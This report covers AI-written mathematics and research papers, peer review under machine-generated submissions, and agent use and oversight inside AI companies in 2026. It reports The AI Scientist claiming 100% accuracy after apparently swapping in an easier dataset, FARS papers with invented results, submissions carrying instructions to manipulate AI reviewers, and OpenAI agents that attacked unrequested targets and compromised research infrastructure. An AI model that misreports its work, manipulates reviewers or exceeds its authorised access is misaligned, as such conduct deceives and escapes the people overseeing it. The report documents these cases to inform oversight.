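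Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate. thezvi (2026) argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, and would have found more by now if there were many to find. This was a fair point about the famous results, which experts looked at immediately, but less convincing for the rest, since few people could have read a long technical paper in the first days. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some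 to contain serious errors.

Reading the papers was a bigger problem than finding mistakes in them. OpenAI's guide to the collection was itself about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list but could not understand the solution. He said that as a journal editor he would have put the paper straight in the bin.

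### Comparing the advice with the release

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. The comparison below uses the company's post, the reports above, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
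| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Published results from such a model and defended the testing |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 722 manuscripts a week after the advice, but kept back a proof about Yang–Mills theory from early September |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future; one mathematician, Hector Pasten, found that the papers he read already cited others better |
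| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Described the manuscripts as raw research data; quality varied widely |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, kept earlier versions public and said it was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave an average for computing power and summaries for ten families, but no model name or full prompts |
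| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what is still unchecked | Formalized fewer than half, promised more and warned that the others might contain errors |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the total of about 4,000, but did not identify the failures |
| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without dates or a named distributor |

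OpenAI acted on most of the items but fully met very few. In August it had released a Lean proof and an account of the model's reasoning for each of its ten results. In October, after taking advice, it released both for a much smaller share of its results. However, it added some things missing in August, notably the number of problems attempted and a public record of corrections.

The missing details matter for judging the model as well as the mathematics. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland thought people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. A list of the problems the model failed to solve would also show what it is bad at, which would be useful to mathematicians and presumably to competitors.

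AGMAI called the release the beginning of a process of human understanding. It left mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed the advice and published no verdict of its own. Peter Woit, who writes a blog at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that nobody was in a better position to judge than AGMAI itself.

AGMAI was not in the loop by the do-nothing test, because the release would have gone ahead without it. It was not really on the loop either, because it had no way to step in. AGMAI meant its advice for every AI company. Anthropic did not follow all of it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November as Lean code without an ordinary written version.

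### OpenAI's reasons and its supporters

OpenAI's practical reason for rejecting AGMAI's first request is that it has to find out what its models can do in order to build better tools for scientists. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company turned to open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. A test made of solved problems can't measure further improvement once a model gets everything right, and the model may also have seen the answers in training.

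Finding the model's weaknesses doesn't fully explain why OpenAI needed 4,000 problems. Woit argues that a much smaller number would have been enough for that, and that the company wanted the prestige that mathematicians attach to solving famous problems. Lee mentions OpenAI's planned stock market launch, at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. These are guesses about motive, and several can be true at once. A large test also covers more areas of mathematics and produces more results that people can use.

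Many experts were delighted with those results. Steven Strogatz, quoted by thezvi, was especially struck by the faster method for multiplying matrices and compared it to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by an enormous margin. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the day of the release was surely one of the biggest in mathematical history, although the release included a proof of a conjecture that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her.

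Some evidence also supports OpenAI's claim that its results lead to new research. By August it could list five papers that followed from its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, including one showing that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers. This counts against the medallists' fear that machine solutions make a subject barren. But the May result was a single discovery, and mathematicians had helped to write a readable version. When hundreds of results appear at once, the same few experts have to divide their attention among them.

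Releasing results quickly can save other mathematicians from duplicating work, a benefit that critics sometimes overlook. A doctoral student who doesn't know that a company has solved her problem may spend another year on it. AGMAI recognised this and asked for publication as soon as possible, even though good exposition and formalization take time. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI could have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have let experts start with the safest results.

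### The call to stop working with OpenAI

Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association described publishing over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of using AGMAI's advice while ignoring the request at the top of that advice.

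The association had 752 members at the time and later passed 1,000. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026) describes two levels of commitment for members. "Vegetarians" refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers and lecture notes with chatbots, while "vegans" use no AI in their research. Sam Raskin of Yale University chose the vegetarian commitment. He says he keeps hearing of people in leading positions in mathematics who take money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it. He gives no names, so the claim is hard to assess.

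A boycott can't do much to slow the production of proofs if a model needs only one prompt for most of them. It could have more effect on what happens afterwards, because companies still want respected mathematicians to check their results, explain them and say that they matter. The medallists argued that an idea from a machine never becomes fully alive without such people. This gives mathematicians some bargaining power for now, but that power will shrink if AI models learn to explain proofs well or if enough other mathematicians are willing to help the companies.

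Early-career mathematicians, who have the least bargaining power, may have lost the most. Buckmaster said the October release had wiped out the research programmes of some of them. Some also feared that they had contributed to the results by using AI tools, and he thought they might become more reluctant to discuss unfinished work in public.

### The committee that held the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI did the opposite with its next big result. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That proof is the first part of a Millennium Prize Problem. The second part, which is still open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it allows no massless particles.

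OpenAI's model produced a written proof of the first part on 9 September, and the company finished formalizing it on 16 October. When OpenAI announced the result ten days later, it kept the 1,147-page text private. It had asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to assemble an independent committee to examine the proof. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook University.

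The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for immediate release, as Woit records in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The committee accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the formal statement matched the problem, and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the members did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which they continued to withhold.

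In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes the weak kind of existence that he says OpenAI proved. His objection is about whether this is the theorem the prize asks for, so the correctness of the proof does not answer it. The committee was well placed to judge, because Jaffe had written that description with Witten, who called the proof a very important milestone. But not all of the committee's members were neutral about OpenAI, since Douglas had greeted the October manuscripts as the start of a new era.

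The committee released the text in late November and conceded that its secrecy had caused much controversy. It compared its role to that of the moderators who screen papers for an online archive. A reader commenting on Woit's post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that a fairer comparison would be moderators who posted a paper's title and abstract but withheld the paper itself. This is the strongest criticism of the arrangement, because OpenAI had already made its claim. Checking before an announcement protects the public from mistakes, but here the secrecy mainly prevented outsiders from examining the claim for a month.

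This criticism is compatible with the complaint that OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts too hastily. A company can take as long as it likes to check a result before announcing it. Once it announces the result, other people need the evidence and an account of which parts nobody has checked.

Publishing everything would not have made the proof easy to understand. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory openly, and Woit described their four-dimensional proof as tens of thousands of pages of unchecked and useless text. The committee soon lost control over the explanation. Within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into written accounts of the proof, which they put online while OpenAI's version was still secret.

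## How journals and conferences handle machine-written research

OpenAI published its October manuscripts without seeking a journal's approval, and no editor could have stopped it. Most researchers can't ignore journals so easily, because their careers depend on getting papers accepted.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern journal to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. It gave researchers a way to announce discoveries and a record of who had made them first. Editors later began asking other researchers to referee papers. Acceptance now puts a finding into the official record, where later authors cite it and editors can correct or retract it. It also gives the authors credit, which universities and funders rely on when hiring and awarding grants. Computer scientists mostly publish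 at conferences instead. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the leading ones in machine learning, and they referee papers much as journals do.

Referees are mostly unpaid. This worked when a paper took months to write and hours to review, because authors could review a few papers in return for having their own reviewed. An AI system can increase the number of submissions without increasing the number of referees.

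### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 and developed with university researchers. It uses existing language models, and the team supplied the software that directs them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps.

1. Ideas. A person names an area of machine learning. The system proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, then searches a database of papers and discards any idea that is too close to existing work.
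2. Experiments. The system writes code and runs it. If the code crashes, or a model that reads images finds a graph misleading, the system marks the attempt as faulty and tries to repair it. It also branches out from the more promising attempts. It starts with a basic working version, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes parts of the method to see what each one contributes. After each stage a language model picks the best attempt to continue from.
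3. Writing. The system fills in a conference template from its notes and graphs, and searches for papers to cite.
4. Review. It generates five reviews of its own paper, and a model in the role of a conference chair combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The version that writes its own starting code takes from several hours to more than 15 hours per paper. Sachs (2026) reports in *AI researchers are coming* that independent researchers who tested the earlier, 2024 version compared its output to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". That version cost $6 to $15 per paper.

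### The blind review trial

In 2025 the team tested an improved version of The AI Scientist by submitting three of its papers to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes papers about methods that failed. The workshop's organisers, ICLR's leaders and a university ethics board gave permission. The three were among 43 papers under review. The human reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. The scores below come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*.

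| Subject of the paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training method meant to help neural networks combine what they have learned | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests in images | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| How wrong labels in the data affect a network's confidence in its answers | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The paper that averaged 6.33 reported that its method had not worked as hoped, which suited the workshop. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but they never made a formal decision because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all its papers whatever the scores. Yamada and colleagues say they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had settled how to disclose and evaluate it. *Nature* published the team's own article about the system in March 2026.

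The trial set a fairly low bar. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. Only one of the AI Scientist's three papers was accepted, and people had selected those three from its output. They didn't edit the papers, but deciding which results deserve attention is also part of research. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) reports that the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The team also found what it called embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting a 2016 source for a type of neural network that dates from 1997.

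A reviewer who reads only the paper can miss fabricated data. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave The AI Scientist a dataset with deliberate errors that made a perfect score impossible. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the system sometimes reported 100% accuracy anyway. It had apparently invented an easier dataset while stating in the paper that it had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the code and the logs of the research process as well as the text.

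### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, held online in October 2025, published machine-written papers openly, which the ICLR trial had avoided doing. Every paper had to name an AI system as its first author, and the human co-authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each stage. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored every complete paper. Human experts then reviewed the 79 with the highest average scores, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

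Authors said that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The acceptance rate was roughly 12% for these almost fully automated papers and 21% for the rest. The gap suggests that human guidance helped, but authors rated their own contributions, and people who guide a system closely may also choose better projects.

The AI reviewers disagreed a lot. On a scale from 1 to 6, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.30 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.23. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. GPT-5's scores were closest to the human experts' scores, differing by 0.91 points on average. But those experts saw only papers the AI reviewers had already passed, so we can't tell from this comparison how many good papers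 the AI reviewers rejected.

An automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the complete submissions. Two papers contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

### Journal articles about machine proofs

Axiom Math, the company that extended the Riemann proof, found a way to get machine results into ordinary journals. A mathematician gives its system, AxiomProver, a problem in plain language. The system translates the problem into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, people write an article explaining the result. Five leading journals had accepted such articles, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, published shortly after OpenAI's unit distance result in May 2026. Alongside its proof of Fel's conjecture, a problem in algebra, Axiom Math (2026) described what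 its staff had supplied and what the system had generated.

Journals benefit when Lean checks a proof and people write the article. Referees can leave the individual steps to Lean and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem and whether anyone will care about the result. The human authors can honestly sign the article because they wrote it. The arrangement also limits the number of submissions, at least while people do the writing. Most of science can't copy it, because no program can certify a clinical trial or a survey the way Lean certifies a proof.

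### One system and its reviewers

In February 2026 the company Analemma started FARS, its Fully Automated Research System, and streamed the work publicly. Tang, Sun and colleagues report in *FARS* (2026) that the system wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, a little over 17 days. It began with nine suggested topics, but more than half of the papers were on topics it found itself. The run cost about $186,000, or roughly $1,120 a paper. That is much more than the first AI Scientist's $15 a paper, but far less than a researcher's salary for the months a paper often takes.

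Suppose that each paper needs three reviews and that each review takes four hours. These are assumptions, and four hours may be too low if the reviewer also reads the code. The 166 papers would then need

166 × 3 × 4 = 1,992 hours,

which is about one person's working year. If FARS ran without a break, it would write about 67 papers a week and occupy 20 full-time reviewers. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the reviews would cost $600 a paper, more than half the cost of producing it. Conferences don't normally see this bill, because their referees volunteer.

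Analemma tried to have all the papers reviewed. An open call drew 583 applications, from which it selected 88 people with reviewing experience, and 55 of them delivered at least one review. They produced 282 valid reviews in about three weeks, short of the 498 needed for three per paper, and 26 papers received none. The reviewers had volunteered specifically for this experiment, so a conference that needed the same effort every month would probably do worse.

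The reviewers used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the mark for acceptance, and the papers they reviewed averaged 3.23. Sixteen papers averaged at least 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviews scored that high. The usual complaint was that the experiments were too narrow to support the claim. Reviewers also had the code and logs, and they flagged integrity problems, such as invented results or methods that didn't match the code, in 39 of the 140 papers.

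An automated reviewer from Stanford gave FARS papers an average score of 5.00. *From FARS to Vibe Research*, a student blog by Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues, gives an average of 4.21 for ICLR 2026 submissions. FARS papers therefore look better than a typical submission when an AI system scores them, but worse when people do.

One paper by FARS, an automated research system, shows how much work a thorough check can take. It claimed a faster way to send data between the parts of a large AI model. The old method reserved 43 places for each destination, while the new one sent 16 items first and the overflow afterward. Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, noticed that the second round would need 27 places to be safe, bringing the total back to 43. Mao then had Claude go through the code. The speed-up came entirely from defects in FARS's version of the old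 method, and the new method had only 16 places in the second round, so it could lose data.

### Submissions and reviews since chatbots

Conferences were struggling with the number of submissions before systems like FARS arrived. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, note that ICML had 33,540 abstracts just after its January 2026 deadline. About ten systems like FARS could produce that many papers in a year for less than $40 million.

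Submission counts alone don't show that AI caused the growth so far. According to Ghebremeskel and colleagues, submissions to NeurIPS rose from 4,856 in 2018 to 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Submissions grew about 40% a year up to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and about 18% a year afterward. Machine learning was attracting people and money throughout. Language models may have kept submissions rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but yearly totals can't separate the effect of AI from that of the field's expansion. Measuring AI's effect on the number or quality of papers would require comparing similar authors who did and didn't use it.

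There is clearer evidence that AI is affecting the content of papers and reviews. Salatino and colleagues cite hundreds of invented references in more than 50 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. People sometimes get references wrong, but they seldom make up papers. The referees evidently did not check these references. Salatino and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that AI wrote 21% of reviews at ICLR. Such estimates usually rest on the style of the text, so the exact figure is uncertain.

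### The rules on authorship and reviewing

Most publishers decided early that AI systems can't be authors, but have been slower to decide how people may use them. The table's arXiv entry comes from Jimenez and colleagues, the ICLR entry from Ghebremeskel and colleagues, and the rest from Salatino and colleagues.

| Issue | Rule or practice |
| --- | --- |
| AI as an author | The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rules it out, as do the computing and engineering societies ACM and IEEE |
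| AI help with writing a paper | Increasingly accepted; ICLR 2026 requires authors to disclose it and can reject papers that don't |
| AI help with the wording of a review | ACM allows it; ICLR 2026 requires disclosure |
| Giving a confidential submission to an AI tool | Conferences mostly prohibit it |
| Suspected misuse of AI in a paper | SIGIR 2026, a conference on search technology, asks reviewers to flag it |
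| Invented references | arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, has publicised sanctions |

Publishers exclude AI systems as authors because an author has to answer for the work, and an AI system can't take ethical or legal responsibility. This leaves nobody to sign a paper that a machine wrote from start to finish, because a person who claimed the ideas would be misleading readers. OpenAI left human names off its August proofs for the same reason. Salatino and colleagues say a human who signs such a paper becomes a proxy for the machine. A label like "responsible editor" would better describe a person who vouches for a paper without claiming its ideas.

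Requiring a human name is useful because a conference can then limit how many papers each person submits. Under a limit of ten a year, the owner of a system that writes 3,500 papers would have to find 350 people willing to sign them. But the limit would restrict productive authors as well as careless ones. It would also affect the heads of large laboratories, whose names go on many papers.

Analemma put every FARS paper on its website but submitted only a small subset to arXiv, after people had checked each paper's facts, references and statement that AI had written it.

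### Who should do the reviewing

Keeping reviews entirely human would preserve independent judgement, but conferences can do little to enforce it because referees work alone at home. Correspondence chess had the same problem, and its organisers gave up policing the use of engines. Even in Analemma's study, reviewers disclosed using a language model for 74.5% of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summaries. Human refereeing also lets errors through. While translating a published proof about finite simple groups into Lean, Axiom Math found counterexamples to one of the claims the proof relied on. The theorem still holds because it has other proofs.

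Having AI review every paper would remove the shortage of reviewers. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, and compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Both were about 66% accurate, counting accepted and rejected papers equally, but they made different errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. The human committee's rates were the reverse, at 17% and 52%.

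This difference matters most when most submissions are weak. If only 100 of 1,000 papers deserved a place, the human committee would, at those rates, accept 48 good papers and 153 weak ones, while the automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 weak ones. Organisers could reduce the problem by requiring a higher score, and current models are much better than the one Yamada and colleagues used. But authors can run the same reviewer themselves. The Stanford tool processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week, according to Salatino and colleagues. Once authors can revise a paper until it scores well, a good score mainly shows that they have done so. Jimenez and colleagues add that AI reviewers may favour proposals that resemble past work.

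Mechanical checks are a much safer use of AI. A program can look up every reference, compare the numbers in the text with those in the tables, and rerun the code. Authors who prepare for these checks have to make the paper more accurate, whereas preparing for an AI reviewer's overall opinion may just make the paper more appealing to read. Referees could then focus on whether the question was interesting and whether the experiment could answer it. They would still have too many papers, so someone has to choose which ones experts review. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a tool for this, tested on 103 FARS papers and their automated reviews. Because those reviews were so far from the human scores, a conference should also send experts a random sample of the low-ranked papers.

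Separate venues are good places to experiment and can keep machine-written papers out of the ordinary queue, but they rely on authors to disclose their use of AI. James Zou of Stanford University, one of the organisers of the AI agents conference Agents4Science, told Science that people have an incentive to hide or minimise that use. Someone who needs a publication for a job application will probably prefer a well-known journal to a conference for machine-written papers. Agents4Science also lets authors submit the same paper elsewhere, so a separate venue may not reduce the work of other referees.

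The most sensible approach for now is to check every submission automatically, require code and logs for machine-run experiments, and have people judge the papers that pass. Conferences could also charge for reviewing and pay the referees. A $600 fee would raise the cost of a FARS paper by more than half, but authors who can't afford it would need exemptions.

### If companies publish for themselves

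Referees take part in a journal's decision to accept a paper, but usually not in its release. FARS's papers and OpenAI's manuscripts were online before anyone had reviewed them.

Journals have lost much of their role in announcing results. In October 2026 Axiom Math released a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis for a large family of zeta functions, along with a Lean version. Axiom says the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the proof the next day to make progress on another famous problem. There had been no time for peer review, and the Lean version meant that referees didn't need to check the proof's correctness. Axiom's list for August to October has 12 results, all linked to arXiv or a site called Hexagon rather than to a journal. Some may still appear in journals, which often take many months to publish.

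Journals have more power over credit. A company can pay its researchers whether or not they publish, but a doctoral student who wants a university post usually needs papers that a committee will recognise. Axiom evidently wanted that recognition too, since it announced its five acceptances to the press. Universities could reduce this power by judging people in other ways, as the Harvard summit proposed for mathematics.

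Outside mathematics, a company that posts a result on its own site still has to persuade people that it's true. Journals could offer an independent review in return for the code, data and logs, but a company that wants to keep them secret can decline and sell its product anyway. Pressure to disclose them would have to come from someone whose approval the company needs, such as a customer or a drug regulator.

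## Who directs automated research inside AI companies

At an AI company, one employer supplies the money and the computers, owns the models that do much of the work and decides what to publish. A university researcher usually needs a funder for money, a computing centre for machine time and a journal for publication. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what AI companies tell them. They learned more in the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI published figures on its own research and Anthropic let an outside group examine its data.

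### How a company hands work to agents

OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its researchers' use of agents into six phases of work: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents did more in every phase in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

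Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate web pages from the training data would make a model better at physics. A team leader agrees that the idea is worth a week of computing time. An agent writes the filter, launches a small training run, monitors it overnight and drafts a summary. The researcher reads the summary, looks through some of the code and asks for a second run with different settings. If the improvement holds up, the researcher still has to persuade whoever is responsible for the next big model to include the filter.

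In this example, the agent works most of the hours, while people set the goal, allocate computing power, check the work and approve the next run. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement at the company, in which people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People make those decisions themselves, but overnight they at most monitor the work and intervene if needed.

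The people directing agents may not watch them closely. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agent work per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, which is too many for anyone to follow step by step.

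The main ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers, who work on how a model behaves after its basic training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought they were still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, and it can be hard to remember who had an idea first in a long exchange with an agent.

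OpenAI has also changed how it describes its goal. In October 2025 it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem" with staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They said a key long-term role for people would be deciding what is worth doing.

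Directing automated research may not take many people. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki imagines a research laboratory inside a data centre, with people in charge of it and setting its goals. He expects a handful of people to be able to do work that once required a huge organisation, and warns of "extremely concentrated power". A company could have people make every important decision and still give almost none of its current researchers a say.

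### How often agents finish the job

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess whether agents had succeeded in sessions with its researchers. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. In the four-to-eight-hour group, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks.

The November update, which used a revised method, counts tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI reports that their estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The results below, grouped by kind of work, come from OpenAI, the Russian article and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single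 tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

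Agents do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at writing software that other people will depend on. Even at monitoring, one job in five fails without help.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks of the same length, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents are good at.

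An average of 46% also means that a researcher can't count on any particular result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmark scores had put the figure at many hours. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than the benchmarks. That seems right, but agents can be useful at less than 80% reliability if someone can easily spot their failures.

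In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That leaves 12% without human help, compared with OpenAI's 46%, but the two companies were counting different things. OpenAI's tasks include monitoring and other work that involves little coding, and its agents also did badly at some kinds of code. DeepMind's 88% includes changes that a person only steered.

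In November, Epoch AI applied a stricter standard: it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

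On Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. OpenAI's staff describe similar weaknesses. An agent can do what a researcher asked, and count as a success in OpenAI's data, while producing work that Epoch wouldn't accept from an employee.

### The time spent checking

Someone has to check which of the agents' results are good. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, each would take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. Agents complete 46 of them correctly, and people redo the other 54 from scratch. Checking takes half an hour per result and catches every failure. Only the 46% comes from OpenAI. The rest is assumed, including that instructing the agents takes no time.

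- Checking: 100 × 0.5 = 50 hours
- Redoing the failures: 54 × 3 = 162 hours
- Total: 212 hours

People save 88 hours. If the agents get 90% right instead, redoing ten tasks takes 30 hours and checking still takes 50, for a total of 80. Checking rises from less than a quarter of the human work to more than 60%. Even if the agents never failed, people would still spend 50 hours checking, at least until they trusted the agents enough to stop.

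More generally, if agents succeed on a share *p* of the tasks, and each task takes *t* hours to do and *c* hours to check, people spend

(1 − *p*)*t* + *c*

hours per task. Delegation therefore saves time only if *c* is less than *pt*. For three-hour tasks at 46% success, the check has to take less than about 83 minutes. At the 25% that agents manage on software for running models, it has to take less than 45. Half an hour may be optimistic for some of this work, since TechRadar notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. On the other hand, people can often repair a failed attempt faster than they could start again.

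The same sums show why a company might check less as its agents improve. If agents are right 90% of the time, someone who checks 20 results at random spends ten hours checking and, on average, six hours redoing the two failures they find. That takes 16 hours instead of 80, but about eight wrong results get through. An error in a chart may not matter much, but one in the environment that trains the next model could affect everything the company builds on that model.

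AI can do some of the checking, but Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Maurice Heumann had a similar problem when he used agents to rebuild a game's code, because the agents' comments biased the agent reviewing their work. He solved it by comparing the code with the original game. Lean can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for a new training method, so people have to run an experiment and decide what the results mean.

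### When OpenAI stopped its own training

People at OpenAI stopped a large part of its research in the summer of 2026. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts that in July the company's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, an incident named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release.

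The next restriction had a smaller effect. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to use it in a more secure environment. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

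OpenAI sensibly concludes that restricting one model shifts the chips to other uses. The rule was meant to contain Astra, not to slow research in general, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But anyone who wants to slow research also has to decide what happens to the computing power.

OpenAI also put more people on safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Its records show 77% more working time in these areas in September than in January, partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved over from other work. OpenAI made all these decisions itself and then chose what to publish about them.

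### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic opened its records to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

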